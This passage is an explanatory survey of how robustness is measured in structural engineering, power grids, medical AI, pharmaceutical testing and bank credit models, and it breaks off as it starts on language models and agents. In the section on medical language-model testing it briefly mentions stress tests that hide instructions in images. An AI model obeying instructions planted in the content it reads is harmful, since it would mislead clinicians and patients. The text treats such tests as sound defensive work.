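Direct risk is the expected cost of the initial damage, and indirect risk is the expected cost of everything that follows from it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an explosion destroys a column, and replacing the column costs €200,000. The direct risk is €20 a year. If losing the column has a 10% chance of bringing down the building, at a further cost of €18 million, the indirect risk is €180 a year. The index is 20/(20 + 180) = 0.1, so nine-tenths of the risk comes from damage that spreads.

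Steel ties between the floors might reduce the chance of collapse from 10% to 1%. The indirect risk would fall to €18 and the index would rise to 20/38, or about 0.53. An index of 1 would mean that damage never spreads.

Because the index is a ratio, it can also improve when a change increases the total risk. If the original building's columns cost ten times as much to replace, the direct risk would be €200 a year and the index would again be about 0.53, but the total risk would have risen from €200 to €380 a year. An engineer should report both risks next to the index, because it is a good guide to whether damage spreads but not to whether a building is safe.

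Grid operators use a simpler rule, called N−1. A grid with N components must keep working within its limits after losing any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose three identical lines, each with a capacity of 500 megawatts (MW), supply a city that needs 1,200 MW. Each line carries 400 MW, but if one fails, the other two have to carry 600 MW each. They overload and switch off in turn, and the city loses power. To satisfy the rule, the operator may send at most 1,000 MW through the three lines.

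After one line fails, the grid still supplies the city but no longer satisfies the rule. With two lines left, the limit is 500 MW, so the operator has to bring in power by another route, start generators near the city or reduce demand. Operators have to restore robustness in this sense after every failure.

N−1 is a worst-case rule that covers only the loss of any single component. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses, and a computer can check them all repeatedly during the day. The same grid has 499,500 possible pairs of losses. Checking them all is much harder, and building enough lines to survive any of them would be very expensive. The rule is reasonable if failures are rare and independent, but much less so in an ice storm, when several lines may come down within the hour.

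### Conditions that nobody declared

One objection to declared conditions is that engineers can only declare what they have thought of. Valot and colleagues' helicopter is an example. The clamp keeps every estimate at or below the maximum take-off weight, so if someone overloads the invented helicopter to 5,300 kg, the estimate still can't exceed 5,000 kg. The ODD sets limits on 14 readings, but weight isn't one of them. Unless the extra load pushes one of those readings past its limit, the software will mark a dangerously low estimate as valid.

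In many other cases, engineers can detect a problem without having foreseen its cause, as with the incomplete files in the promotion software. If an engine reading goes out of range for any reason, the weight estimate becomes invalid, and the crew can go back to the pessimistic sum that operators use today. This works only if there is a safe fallback, which is easier to provide for a weight estimate than for an aircraft that is flying itself.

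Limits on single readings can miss unusual combinations, because each of the 14 readings may be normal even when no helicopter in the data ever produced them together. Valot and colleagues can write rules that involve several readings, and their system also has a second model for detecting data unlike the training data. But that model learns without labelled examples, which the draft of ED-324 doesn't cover. The draft therefore provides no way to approve the part of the system best placed to detect unforeseen conditions.

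Monitoring vehicles in service addresses what detection misses. Under the UN rules, manufacturers have to investigate safety-relevant events and use what they learn. If cars repeatedly brake for the shadow of a new kind of bridge, the manufacturer can add the bridge to its scenarios. But someone has to encounter the unforeseen condition first. That may be acceptable if the car only stops suddenly on an empty road, but not if someone is killed.

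The approach used for buildings and grids depends even less on foresight. An engineer who removes a column from the calculation doesn't need to know whether a gas explosion, a lorry or an earthquake destroyed it. Car engineers can do the same by switching off each sensor in turn and checking that the car can still stop safely. This answers the objection well when a part stops working, but less well when a part keeps working and gives plausible but false readings.

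This approach also relies on parts failing one at a time. Ten thousand cars running the same software share its mistakes, and a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights could make all the cars there stop at once. Even if each car followed its safety case, together they could block fire engines. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding to the UN rules an emergency recovery plan for such fleet-level failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

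## Medicine and pharmaceuticals: holding up across patients, sites and equipment

Clinicians ask whether a diagnostic model works for patients, hospitals and scanners other than the ones its developers used. This matters because a hospital can't choose its patients the way transport engineers can limit a shuttle to tested streets, and it often uses equipment it bought years ago.

Their main test is external validation. The developer runs the finished model, without further changes, on data from a hospital that contributed nothing to its training. Internal validation uses new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. X-rays from one hospital are taken on the same machines, by staff with the same habits, and show similar kinds of patient. A model can learn from any of these similarities and still do well on held-back images, so an internal test may not reveal that it depends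 on them. The tuberculosis classifier that did worse on American X-rays went through an external test.

### Eight concepts in the medical literature

Medical researchers also use "robust" in many other senses. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to March 2023 and included 274 records. They extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and concept of robustness, since one paper could cover several, and sorted them into eight concepts.

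| Concept | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | The input, usually by accident | A blurred or rotated image |
| Missing data | How much of the input is available | A COVID-19 model without some of its usual inputs |
| Label noise | The labels used in training | Experts disagree about a diagnosis |
| Imbalanced data | How rare one outcome is | 11% of COVID-19 patients died and 89% survived |
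| Feature extraction and selection | The measurements that the model uses | Features from ultrasound images with different contrast |
| Model specification and learning | The developer's settings and training method | Different settings for the same algorithm |
| External data and domain shift | Patients, sites or equipment | Another CT scanner or radiation dose |
| Adversarial attacks | The input, on purpose | Replaced words in a clinical note |

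Input perturbations were the most common concept, with 27% of the combinations, and imbalanced data the least common, with 3%. Several of the eight concepts mainly concern how developers build a model. A vendor can call a model robust after showing that its results hardly depend on the training settings, but that doesn't show how the model will perform with a hospital's own scanners.

The kind of robustness researchers tested depended on the type of data and model. They examined robustness to missing data in 20% of the applications that used clinical data such as patient records, where gaps are common. They examined robustness to the choice of features in 33% of the applications that used measurements derived from images, because these contain many candidate features and developers usually keep only some. They tested adversarial attacks only on deep neural networks, in 15% of those applications,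 and almost always with images.

Some of this makes sense, since a model that uses only X-rays has no laboratory values that could go missing. The pattern for attacks is harder to justify on clinical grounds. Balendran and colleagues explain it by noting that these attacks keep an image looking the same to a person, which makes them less suited to tables of numbers. They also point out that developers create most of these attacks themselves and that clinics don't encounter them. But somebody could still try to mislead a simpler model by falsifying a patient's record, and the lack of published tests is no evidence that the attempt would fail.

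The percentages show how often researchers studied each problem, not how often it occurs in hospitals. The search relied mostly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so it probably missed studies that ran the same tests but called them tests of "stability" or "reliability".

### A pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on the combined X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

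The model did about as well in Indiana as at its home hospitals, where it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when the researchers tested it on each separately. The 0.931 on the pooled images was misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining the lungs, would score 0.861 on those images.

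A network can easily learn to identify which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do this instead of identifying disease, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

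They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on both home hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
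| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers changed the one factor that made the shortcut useful and the home score rose with it. The Indiana scores are less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each score could be off by nearly 0.1 in either direction. That margin could explain the apparent decline from 0.732 to 0.641, but not the gap between 0.899 and 0.641.

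### What a change in AUROC leaves out

The usual measure of robustness to a new site is the change in AUROC. For the pneumonia model, AUROC fell by 0.116 between the test on pooled data from its home hospitals and the test in Indiana. The drop can be large because the home score was too high, as it was for this model, so a developer should also report results for each home hospital separately.

AUROC is also a poor measure of the work a model creates. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off in each test so that the model caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. It correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled home images, but only 23% in Indiana. It would have raised about 2,900 false alarms there to find 38 of the 39 cases.

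A model is well calibrated when the risks it predicts match how often the disease actually occurs. Of 100 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 should have the disease. On a plot of actual frequency against predicted risk, the slope should be 1. Zech and colleagues found slopes ranging from 0.047, for a model they trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, to 10.4, for one they trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. At a slope of 0.047, a rise of 20 percentage points in predicted risk corresponds to a rise of only about one point in actual frequency.

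AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Calibration matters if a doctor prescribes antibiotics whenever the predicted risk is above 30%, but not if a radiologist uses the model only to decide which X-ray to read first. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking, since a hospital with enough local data can rescale the predictions without retraining the model.

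Subgroup gaps are differences in performance between groups of patients at the same site. Suppose a model finds 94% of cases among 900 patients with a disease and 74% among 100 others with the same disease. Its overall recall is 92%, which hides the gap. With only 100 cases in the smaller group, chance could move the 74% by about nine points either way, so a developer who wants to measure such gaps has to recruit extra patients from small groups. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, reports that an eye-screening system trained on images from a Chinese population had lower specificity for Aboriginal Australian patients than for other Australians.

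Some models use measurements that software takes from an image, such as the texture of a tumour. Researchers often test these measurements by scanning the same patients twice and checking whether the results agree. A common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between patients. If the variance between patients is 9 and the variance between repeated scans of one patient is 1, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In a group of similar patients, where the variance between patients is only 1, the same variance between scans gives a correlation of 0.5. A measurement that passes in a mixed group may therefore be useless for telling apart patients at the same stage of a disease. Good agreement also doesn't show that the measurement is related to the disease.

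### Rejected photographs in Thailand

A system can work poorly at a new site even if it gives no wrong diagnoses. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes to check for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and a specialist may take up to ten weeks to read the photographs. Google developed a model that could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and return a result within ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in 11 clinics used the model.

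The developers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones, but the nurses often worked in bad light and saw dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Staff told these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that slow internet connections added to the delays, with each image taking 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

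By the standards of road transport, the system acted correctly, because it detected an input outside its domain of use and handed the case to a person. Its rejections may often have been correct as well. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports an earlier test on stored Thai photographs, in which experts re-examined a sample of images where the model and the local graders disagreed about quality. The experts agreed with the model 71% of the time.

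Each time the system rejects a photograph, a patient without a car may lose a day's wages. A fallback that is acceptable once a month can be unacceptable for every fifth photograph. If a model rejects 20% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of all photographs, though a study that counted only accepted images would report 95%. A robustness goal for such a system therefore needs a limit on rejections as well as on errors. The 2025 review of eye screening found rates of unusable images between 3% and 24%, so the limit would make a real difference.

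Part of the remedy lay outside the model. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that the team had eye specialists review rejected images together with the patient's medical records, instead of referring every such patient automatically. *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* (2026) reports that the device rejected 17.5% of pictures in Uganda and 2.6% in Bangladesh, and that the rate fell after health workers received more training. In both cases, the whole screening process had to be robust, including the people who took the pictures.

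*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of the Thai system, reports more favourable results. It covered 7,651 patients in the national screening programme and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. This supports a claim that the diagnoses hold up in Thai clinics, but it doesn't settle whether the rejections are tolerable, because the reported referral rate of 31.5% combines disease, poor eyesight and unusable images. Google also funded all its published studies in Thailand and India, and most of their authors worked for or advised the company, according to *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*. The same review calls the clinic study candid about its difficulties, which makes that study's unflattering findings more credible.

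### Small deliberate changes in the pharmaceutical laboratory

Chemists who test medicines use "robustness" in a much narrower sense. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes shared technical guidelines for drug regulators and manufacturers. Under its guidelines on analytical procedures, Q2 and Q14, a laboratory method is robust if small, deliberate changes to its settings barely affect the result.

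Suppose a laboratory measures how much of a drug each tablet contains. It dissolves the tablet and pumps the liquid through a column that separates the ingredients, so that they reach a detector one after another. The method specifies a pH of 3.0, a temperature of 30 °C and a flow of 1.0 millilitre per minute. The laboratory decides in advance that the result for a 100 mg tablet must stay between 99 and 101 mg. An analyst then runs the method at pH 2.9 and 3.1, at 28 and 32 °C, and at 0.9 and 1.1 millilitres per minute. If every result is within the limit, the method is robust over those ranges.

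Testing every combination of high and low values for seven settings would take 2⁷ = 128 runs. A standard design can estimate the separate effect of each setting from eight runs. Each setting is high in four runs and low in the other four, and its effect is the difference between the two averages. The design assumes that the settings don't strongly influence one another's effects. If a high temperature causes a problem only at a high pH, the analyst may attribute the problem to the wrong setting.

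Suppose that at pH 3.1 an impurity reaches the detector together with the drug and the reading jumps to 104 mg. The laboratory can keep its method and either control the pH more tightly or check before each batch that the two substances reach the detector separately. Clinics can sometimes improve conditions too, for example with better lighting for nurses' photographs, but they can't control how patients differ.

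The ICH guidelines use other terms for what clinicians call robustness. Intermediate precision is agreement between results from different days, analysts and instruments in one laboratory, and reproducibility is agreement between results from different laboratories. Under these definitions, a manufacturer can correctly call a method robust before any other laboratory has tried it.

### Are the tests of medical language models realistic?

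A language model's answer can change with the wording of a question, so testing one for medicine means deciding which changes in wording matter. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies from 2024 and 2025 to see whether each test resembled something a clinician could plausibly ask or write in routine work. The question could contain mistakes, as long as they were ones that occur in practice.

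Only 11 of the 33 studies met this standard throughout, and three met it in part. Of the rest, 15 relied on what the reviewers call intentional misrepresentation, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong answer is right or hiding instructions in an image. Three used input that no clinic would produce, for example by replacing key medical terms with a placeholder, where a real record would say "not documented". One changed a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex, without any clinical reason. Medical experts took part in 19 studies, but only eight of those were plausible, so their involvement didn't ensure a realistic test.

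The classification involves judgement. One study tested whether small talk with a medical provider affects ChatGPT's advice. The reviewers counted it as implausible, although small talk is common in consultations. Their standard also concerns clinicians, but many people with symptoms now ask a chatbot directly and may insist on something false. A hospital whose software reads outside documents has reason to test for hidden instructions, even if no doctor would write them. Chang and colleagues accept that such stress tests are essential for finding failures, but they rightly object to treating the results as evidence about routine use.

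Realistic tests can be harder to pass than artificial ones. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study published in February 2026 in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but with less than 35% accuracy when people described the same kind of problem in conversation. The only perturbation was the ordinary user, with no attack on the system or garbled input. Newer chatbots may do better. Nearly all the studies in the 2026 review would have missed such a failure because they tested replies to single prompts, whereas a diagnosis usually develops over several exchanges.

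### What device regulators ask for

In 2020 the rules for US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance and Europe's CE mark focused mainly on accuracy, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Later guidance addresses more of the problems seen in Thailand. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting results separately for relevant subgroups and having a plan to monitor performance after release.

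Another FDA guidance, from December 2024, lets manufacturers describe future changes to a model, along with the tests and acceptance criteria for each. A company could specify how it will retrain its software for a new scanner and what score the new version must reach. This comes close to a robustness goal because the company must commit to the required score before it sees the result.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use. It also requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence once a device is on the market. For high-risk systems, the AI Act of 2024 adds the duties in Article 15, and its Article 10 requires data to reflect the geographical and functional setting of use. In June 2025 the EU's expert groups on medical devices and AI published joint guidance that treats the two laws as complementary.

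Neither the American nor the European texts set a general limit on how far performance may fall between hospitals, so a manufacturer has to propose and defend one for its own device. A buyer can't tell from clearance alone how much performance may drop at its own site.

### Will it work at the next hospital?

A model that has passed at several hospitals may still fail at the next one. If it meets its goal at three randomly chosen hospitals, the true share of hospitals where it would fail could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten successes out of ten lower that limit to 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 out of 59. Real studies provide weaker evidence, because hospitals that volunteer for research probably differ from those that don't.

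Testing a model at more sites doesn't help if the data from every site has the same flaw. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube instead. It could then pass tests on stored images from a hundred hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need the tube.

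A model built for a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and one kind stored its images with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

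The objection is correct about guarantees, but medicine doesn't demand guarantees of drugs. Clinical trials failed to reveal that thalidomide harms unborn children, and the scandal led to systems for tracking side effects after a drug goes on sale. Balendran and colleagues mention proposals to monitor medical AI in the same way. External validation can also be more informative than the number of successes suggests if researchers choose sites that differ in ways likely to matter, such as scanner, disease rate and type of patient. A failure then points to a cause, as it did with the pneumonia model.

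The next hospital can also test the model on its own recent patients before anyone acts on the output. This is the most direct answer to the objection, but it takes a lot of data where disease is rare. In the Indiana data, about one X-ray in 100 showed pneumonia, so collecting 100 cases would take roughly 10,000 X-rays, each with a reliable diagnosis. A small hospital may need years to collect that many and would have to rely partly on results from similar hospitals.

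Other checks don't require confirmed diagnoses. Staff can compare the share of rejected images and the average predicted risk with the figures from earlier sites, and repeat the comparison whenever the hospital buys a scanner or updates its software. A clinic could notice within a day that a system rejects one in five photographs, but it would need hundreds of confirmed diagnoses to find out that the system misses 15% of cases instead of 10%.

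## Finance: holding up as the population and the economy change

Bankers and their supervisors call a model robust if its outputs stay reliable as the economy and the mix of loan applicants change. After making a loan, a bank may not know for a year or more whether its credit model's prediction about the borrower was correct, while a hospital can often check a diagnosis within weeks. By then, interest rates may have risen, employers may have cut jobs, and different kinds of people may be applying for loans.

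A model's outputs can change and still be reliable. If a recession doubles the share of borrowers who default, a model that keeps predicting the old share has failed. The Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement*, which covers the models the US central bank uses to test large banks, calls for "robust and stable" models in a similar sense. The models' projections should change because risks, scenarios or methods have changed, not because of "transitory factors".

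Two kinds of distribution shift matter for credit models. The population of applicants can change, for example when a bank starts advertising to students, and so can the relation between a borrower's finances and the chance of default. A bank can measure a change in applicants as soon as applications arrive, but it needs months or years of repayments to measure a change in that relation.

### Guidance in the US, the UK and the EU

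Until 2026 the main American text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 after the letter it was attached to. In it, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked banks to change a model's inputs slightly and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range, and to try extreme inputs "to verify that the model is robust". Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a 4% chance of default. Lowering her income by 2% might raise that to 4.1%, while a jump to 9% would suggest that the model is unstable. Banks also had reason to change several inputs at once, because a small fall in income and a small rise in debt might each barely change the estimate but together cause the jump.

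On 17 April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced this text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers AI such as a bank's credit-scoring model trained on past loans, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, as announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

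Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the exclusion of generative AI because the old text had left banks unsure what supervisors expected, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). The OCC issued a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI in November 2026, which also creates no new requirements. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), notes that a single validation may not be enough to establish robustness when a system's behaviour changes whenever a vendor updates it or someone edits its prompt.

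In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. It has no separate rules for AI, but Deloitte's *From principle to practice* advises banks to apply it in full to any AI model that meets its definition of a model. At meetings described in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several firms called the principles pragmatic, and several doubted that, as generative and agentic AI spread, they could keep validating models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs.

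The EU has no single counterpart. Its Capital Requirements Regulation sets binding rules for banks that use their own credit models to calculate capital, and the European Banking Authority has separate guidelines on stress testing. The European Central Bank added machine learning to its guide to internal models in 2025. The AI Act classes software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that detects financial fraud, so only the credit software has to meet Article 15.

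The table compares the texts. Back-testing means comparing a model's forecasts with what happened in a period that its developers did not use.

| | US, 2011 (withdrawn) | US, 2026 | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Small changes to inputs, alone and together | Not mentioned | Tests to find the limits of acceptable performance | Effect of single risk factors on the bank |
| Stress tests | Extreme inputs | Not mentioned | Plausible changes in the economy and the bank's customers | Severe but plausible recessions |
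| Outcome analysis | Back-testing against expected ranges | Comparison with real outcomes and the bank's own thresholds | Tests on real data from varied economic conditions | Comparison of predicted and actual default rates in each risk grade |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with a review at least once a year | Ongoing, with a frequency that depends on the model | Regular tests against the bank's own limits | Regular checks of performance and stability |

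A large American bank could now drop the first two tests and still follow the guidance. It would still have a reason to run them, because it bears the losses from a bad model, but an outsider can no longer assume that it runs them. None of the four texts sets a general limit on how far a model's performance may fall.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to measure how much their applicants have changed. An analyst divides the model's scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now with the share when the bank built the model:

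PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the original share in band i, aᵢ is the current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares haven't changed. Suppose a bank uses three bands.

| Band | Original share | Current share | Difference | ln(current/original) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
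| High risk | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to about 0.063. By custom, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth investigating, and above 0.25 means a major change that may require a new model. The bank in the example would therefore take no action, even though its share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

Analysts usually trace these cut-offs to Edward Lewis's handbook *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*, from the early 1990s. In *Statistical Properties of the Population Stability Index* (2020), Yurdakul and Naranjo object that banks use the cut-offs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bands and n and m are the sizes of the two samples. A small lender that compares two groups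 of 100 applicants in ten bands should expect about 0.18 by chance, which counts as a moderate change. A bank with 10,000 applicants in each group should expect only 0.0018. An index of 0.09 would be 50 times that level but would still count as little change.

The index also depends on how the bands are drawn. If the bank in the example merged its medium and high bands, the result would fall from 0.063 to 0.041 with the same applicants. The cut-offs help a bank decide which of its hundreds of models to examine first, but a bank that wants a pass mark should derive one from its own sample sizes and the cost of missing a change.

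### Stable scores from a model that has become wrong

More seriously, the index can be zero while a model's predictions are badly wrong. Suppose the bank has 10,000 borrowers in the original proportions, and the model predicts that 1% of the low-risk group, 4% of the medium group and 10% of the high-risk group will default, for a total of 50 + 120 + 200 = 370 defaults. A recession then doubles the default rate in every group, and 740 people default. Nobody's score has changed, so the PSI is zero. AUROC hardly moves either, because the model still ranks borrowers in the right order.

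The model can also remain accurate when the index shows a shift. If the proportions change to 40%, 30% and 30%, the model predicts 460 defaults. If 460 people do default, the model is still working well and the bank has riskier customers.

The objection is therefore right about any bank that treats a low PSI as proof of robustness. A bank can correct this by comparing predictions with outcomes in each band. The 2011 guidance explicitly stated that good results on held-back data are no substitute for this kind of back-testing. In the recession example, the comparison would clearly reveal the error, since chance alone would rarely move the count of 370 by more than about 40.

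But the comparison comes late, and the bank may lend to thousands more people while it waits. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended using "early warning" measures alongside back-testing for models with long horizons. A bank could track the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. If that share doubles, the bank can tighten its lending well before the year is over. These measures can mislead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many lenders let customers postpone payments, so a borrower without a missed payment might have been unable to pay.

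### Stress tests, and what happened to mortgage models

Supervisors use "stress test" both for testing a model with extreme inputs, as in the 2011 guidance, and for testing a whole bank. To test a bank, they describe a recession and use models to estimate how much capital the bank would have left. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) applied to 32 banks, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.

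Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12%. Its model estimates loan losses of $0.6 billion for each extra point of unemployment and $0.09 billion for each 1% fall in house prices. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises 5.5 points and house prices fall 30%, so the estimated losses are $3.3 billion + $2.7 billion = $6 billion. If the bank earns $2 billion in the meantime and its risk-weighted assets don't change, it has $8 billion of capital left, a ratio of 8%, which is above the basic American minimum of 4.5%.

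The result is reliable only if both the scenario and the model behind it are sound. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues asked which of the two had gone wrong before the American housing crash. They reproduce an August 2005 forecast in which analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated losses on a pool of risky mortgages.

| Scenario for house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
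|---|---|---|
| Rise of 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise of 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| No growth for three years, then 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall of 5% a year for three years, then growth of 5% | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts knew that falling prices would be disastrous, and called the last scenario "meltdown". But they gave it a probability of only 5%, so the probability-weighted average loss was 6.0%, barely more than the loss in the middle scenario. American house prices then fell by more than a quarter, about twice the fall in the worst scenario.

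Gerardi and colleagues also fitted their own models to data that lenders had at the time. These models predicted a large rise in foreclosures when given a large fall in house prices, although those that followed individual loans predicted a smaller rise than occurred. The models were therefore partly robust, and much of the error came from analysts underestimating the chance of such a fall. Back-testing during the boom wouldn't have corrected this, because prices were still rising.

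In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and works back to events that could have caused the failure, so it doesn't have to choose a scenario first. American supervisors set out this method in the Federal Register (2012). For the invented bank, failure might mean a capital ratio of 4.5%. To reach that ratio, it would have to lose $9.5 billion on its loans, or $7.5 billion after earnings. For example, a rise in unemployment of 8.7 points together with a 47.5% fall in house prices could cause that loss.

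The bank could fail in a milder recession than this, because the calculation assumes that the effects of the two causes simply add up. People who lose their jobs while owing more than their homes are worth may default much more often than either problem alone would suggest. The method is more valuable for finding causes that a recession scenario leaves out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after higher interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Bankers who started from "we cannot repay our depositors" would have had a good chance of thinking of this, while a scenario with falling interest rates would not have revealed it.

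Supervisors also want their own results to be stable. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to reduce swings in the capital requirements that it bases on stress tests. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* reports that this and the other changes should roughly halve the swings. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the decision and said it would significantly weaken the test. Averaging also makes requirements slower to reflect real increases in risk. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3 to 5 points because its loans have become riskier, the average is 4, so the requirement at first reflects only half of the increase.

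### When a lending model changes its borrowers

Borrowers and lenders respond to credit models. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome or the data the model later receives. For example, applicants may pay down a credit card just before applying because they know the model counts card debt. Their scores improve, although their finances may be no better a month later.

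The price of a loan can also produce this effect. Suppose a bank charges more when it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments push some borrowers into default. In one group, the default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate, so a prediction of 4% leads to 6% defaults. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 6%, and the higher price leads to 7%. The next rounds give 7.5% and 7.75%, and the figures settle at 8%, where prediction and outcome agree. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches one if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If each percentage point of predicted defaults added more than one percentage point of actual defaults, the predictions in this example would keep rising.

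The model predicts an 8% default rate and passes every back-test, but a quarter of the defaults happened only because the bank raised its price above the level for a 4% risk. Outcome analysis can catch errors that stable scores hide, but it can't detect this problem because the predictions are correct.

Lenders can respond to a model too. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied risky American mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders were selling a growing share of their loans to investors. The investors relied on reported facts such as credit scores, so lenders had less reason to consider anything else, such as whether an applicant was about to lose a job. As a result, new borrowers were riskier than earlier borrowers with the same reported facts. A model fitted to the earlier loans underestimated later defaults, especially where unreported facts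 mattered most. A population stability index (PSI) based on the reported credit scores could have stayed low throughout.

A bank can run an experiment to measure how its own prices affect defaults. In the pricing example, it could offer a random group of borrowers the price for a 4% risk and compare their default rate with that of borrowers who pay the price for an 8% risk. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 6% and 8%, it would need about 2,500 borrowers in each group, and it would have to repeat the experiment when the economy changed.

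## Language models and agents: holding up against rewording, misuse and planted instructions

A large language model can respond to any text, and the same model may correct a student's essay and plan somebody's holiday, whereas a bank's credit model takes a fixed list of facts about a borrower and returns one number. An agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, change a database or pay a bill. Developers of these systems use "robust" for at least four goals, and a model can meet one while badly missing another.

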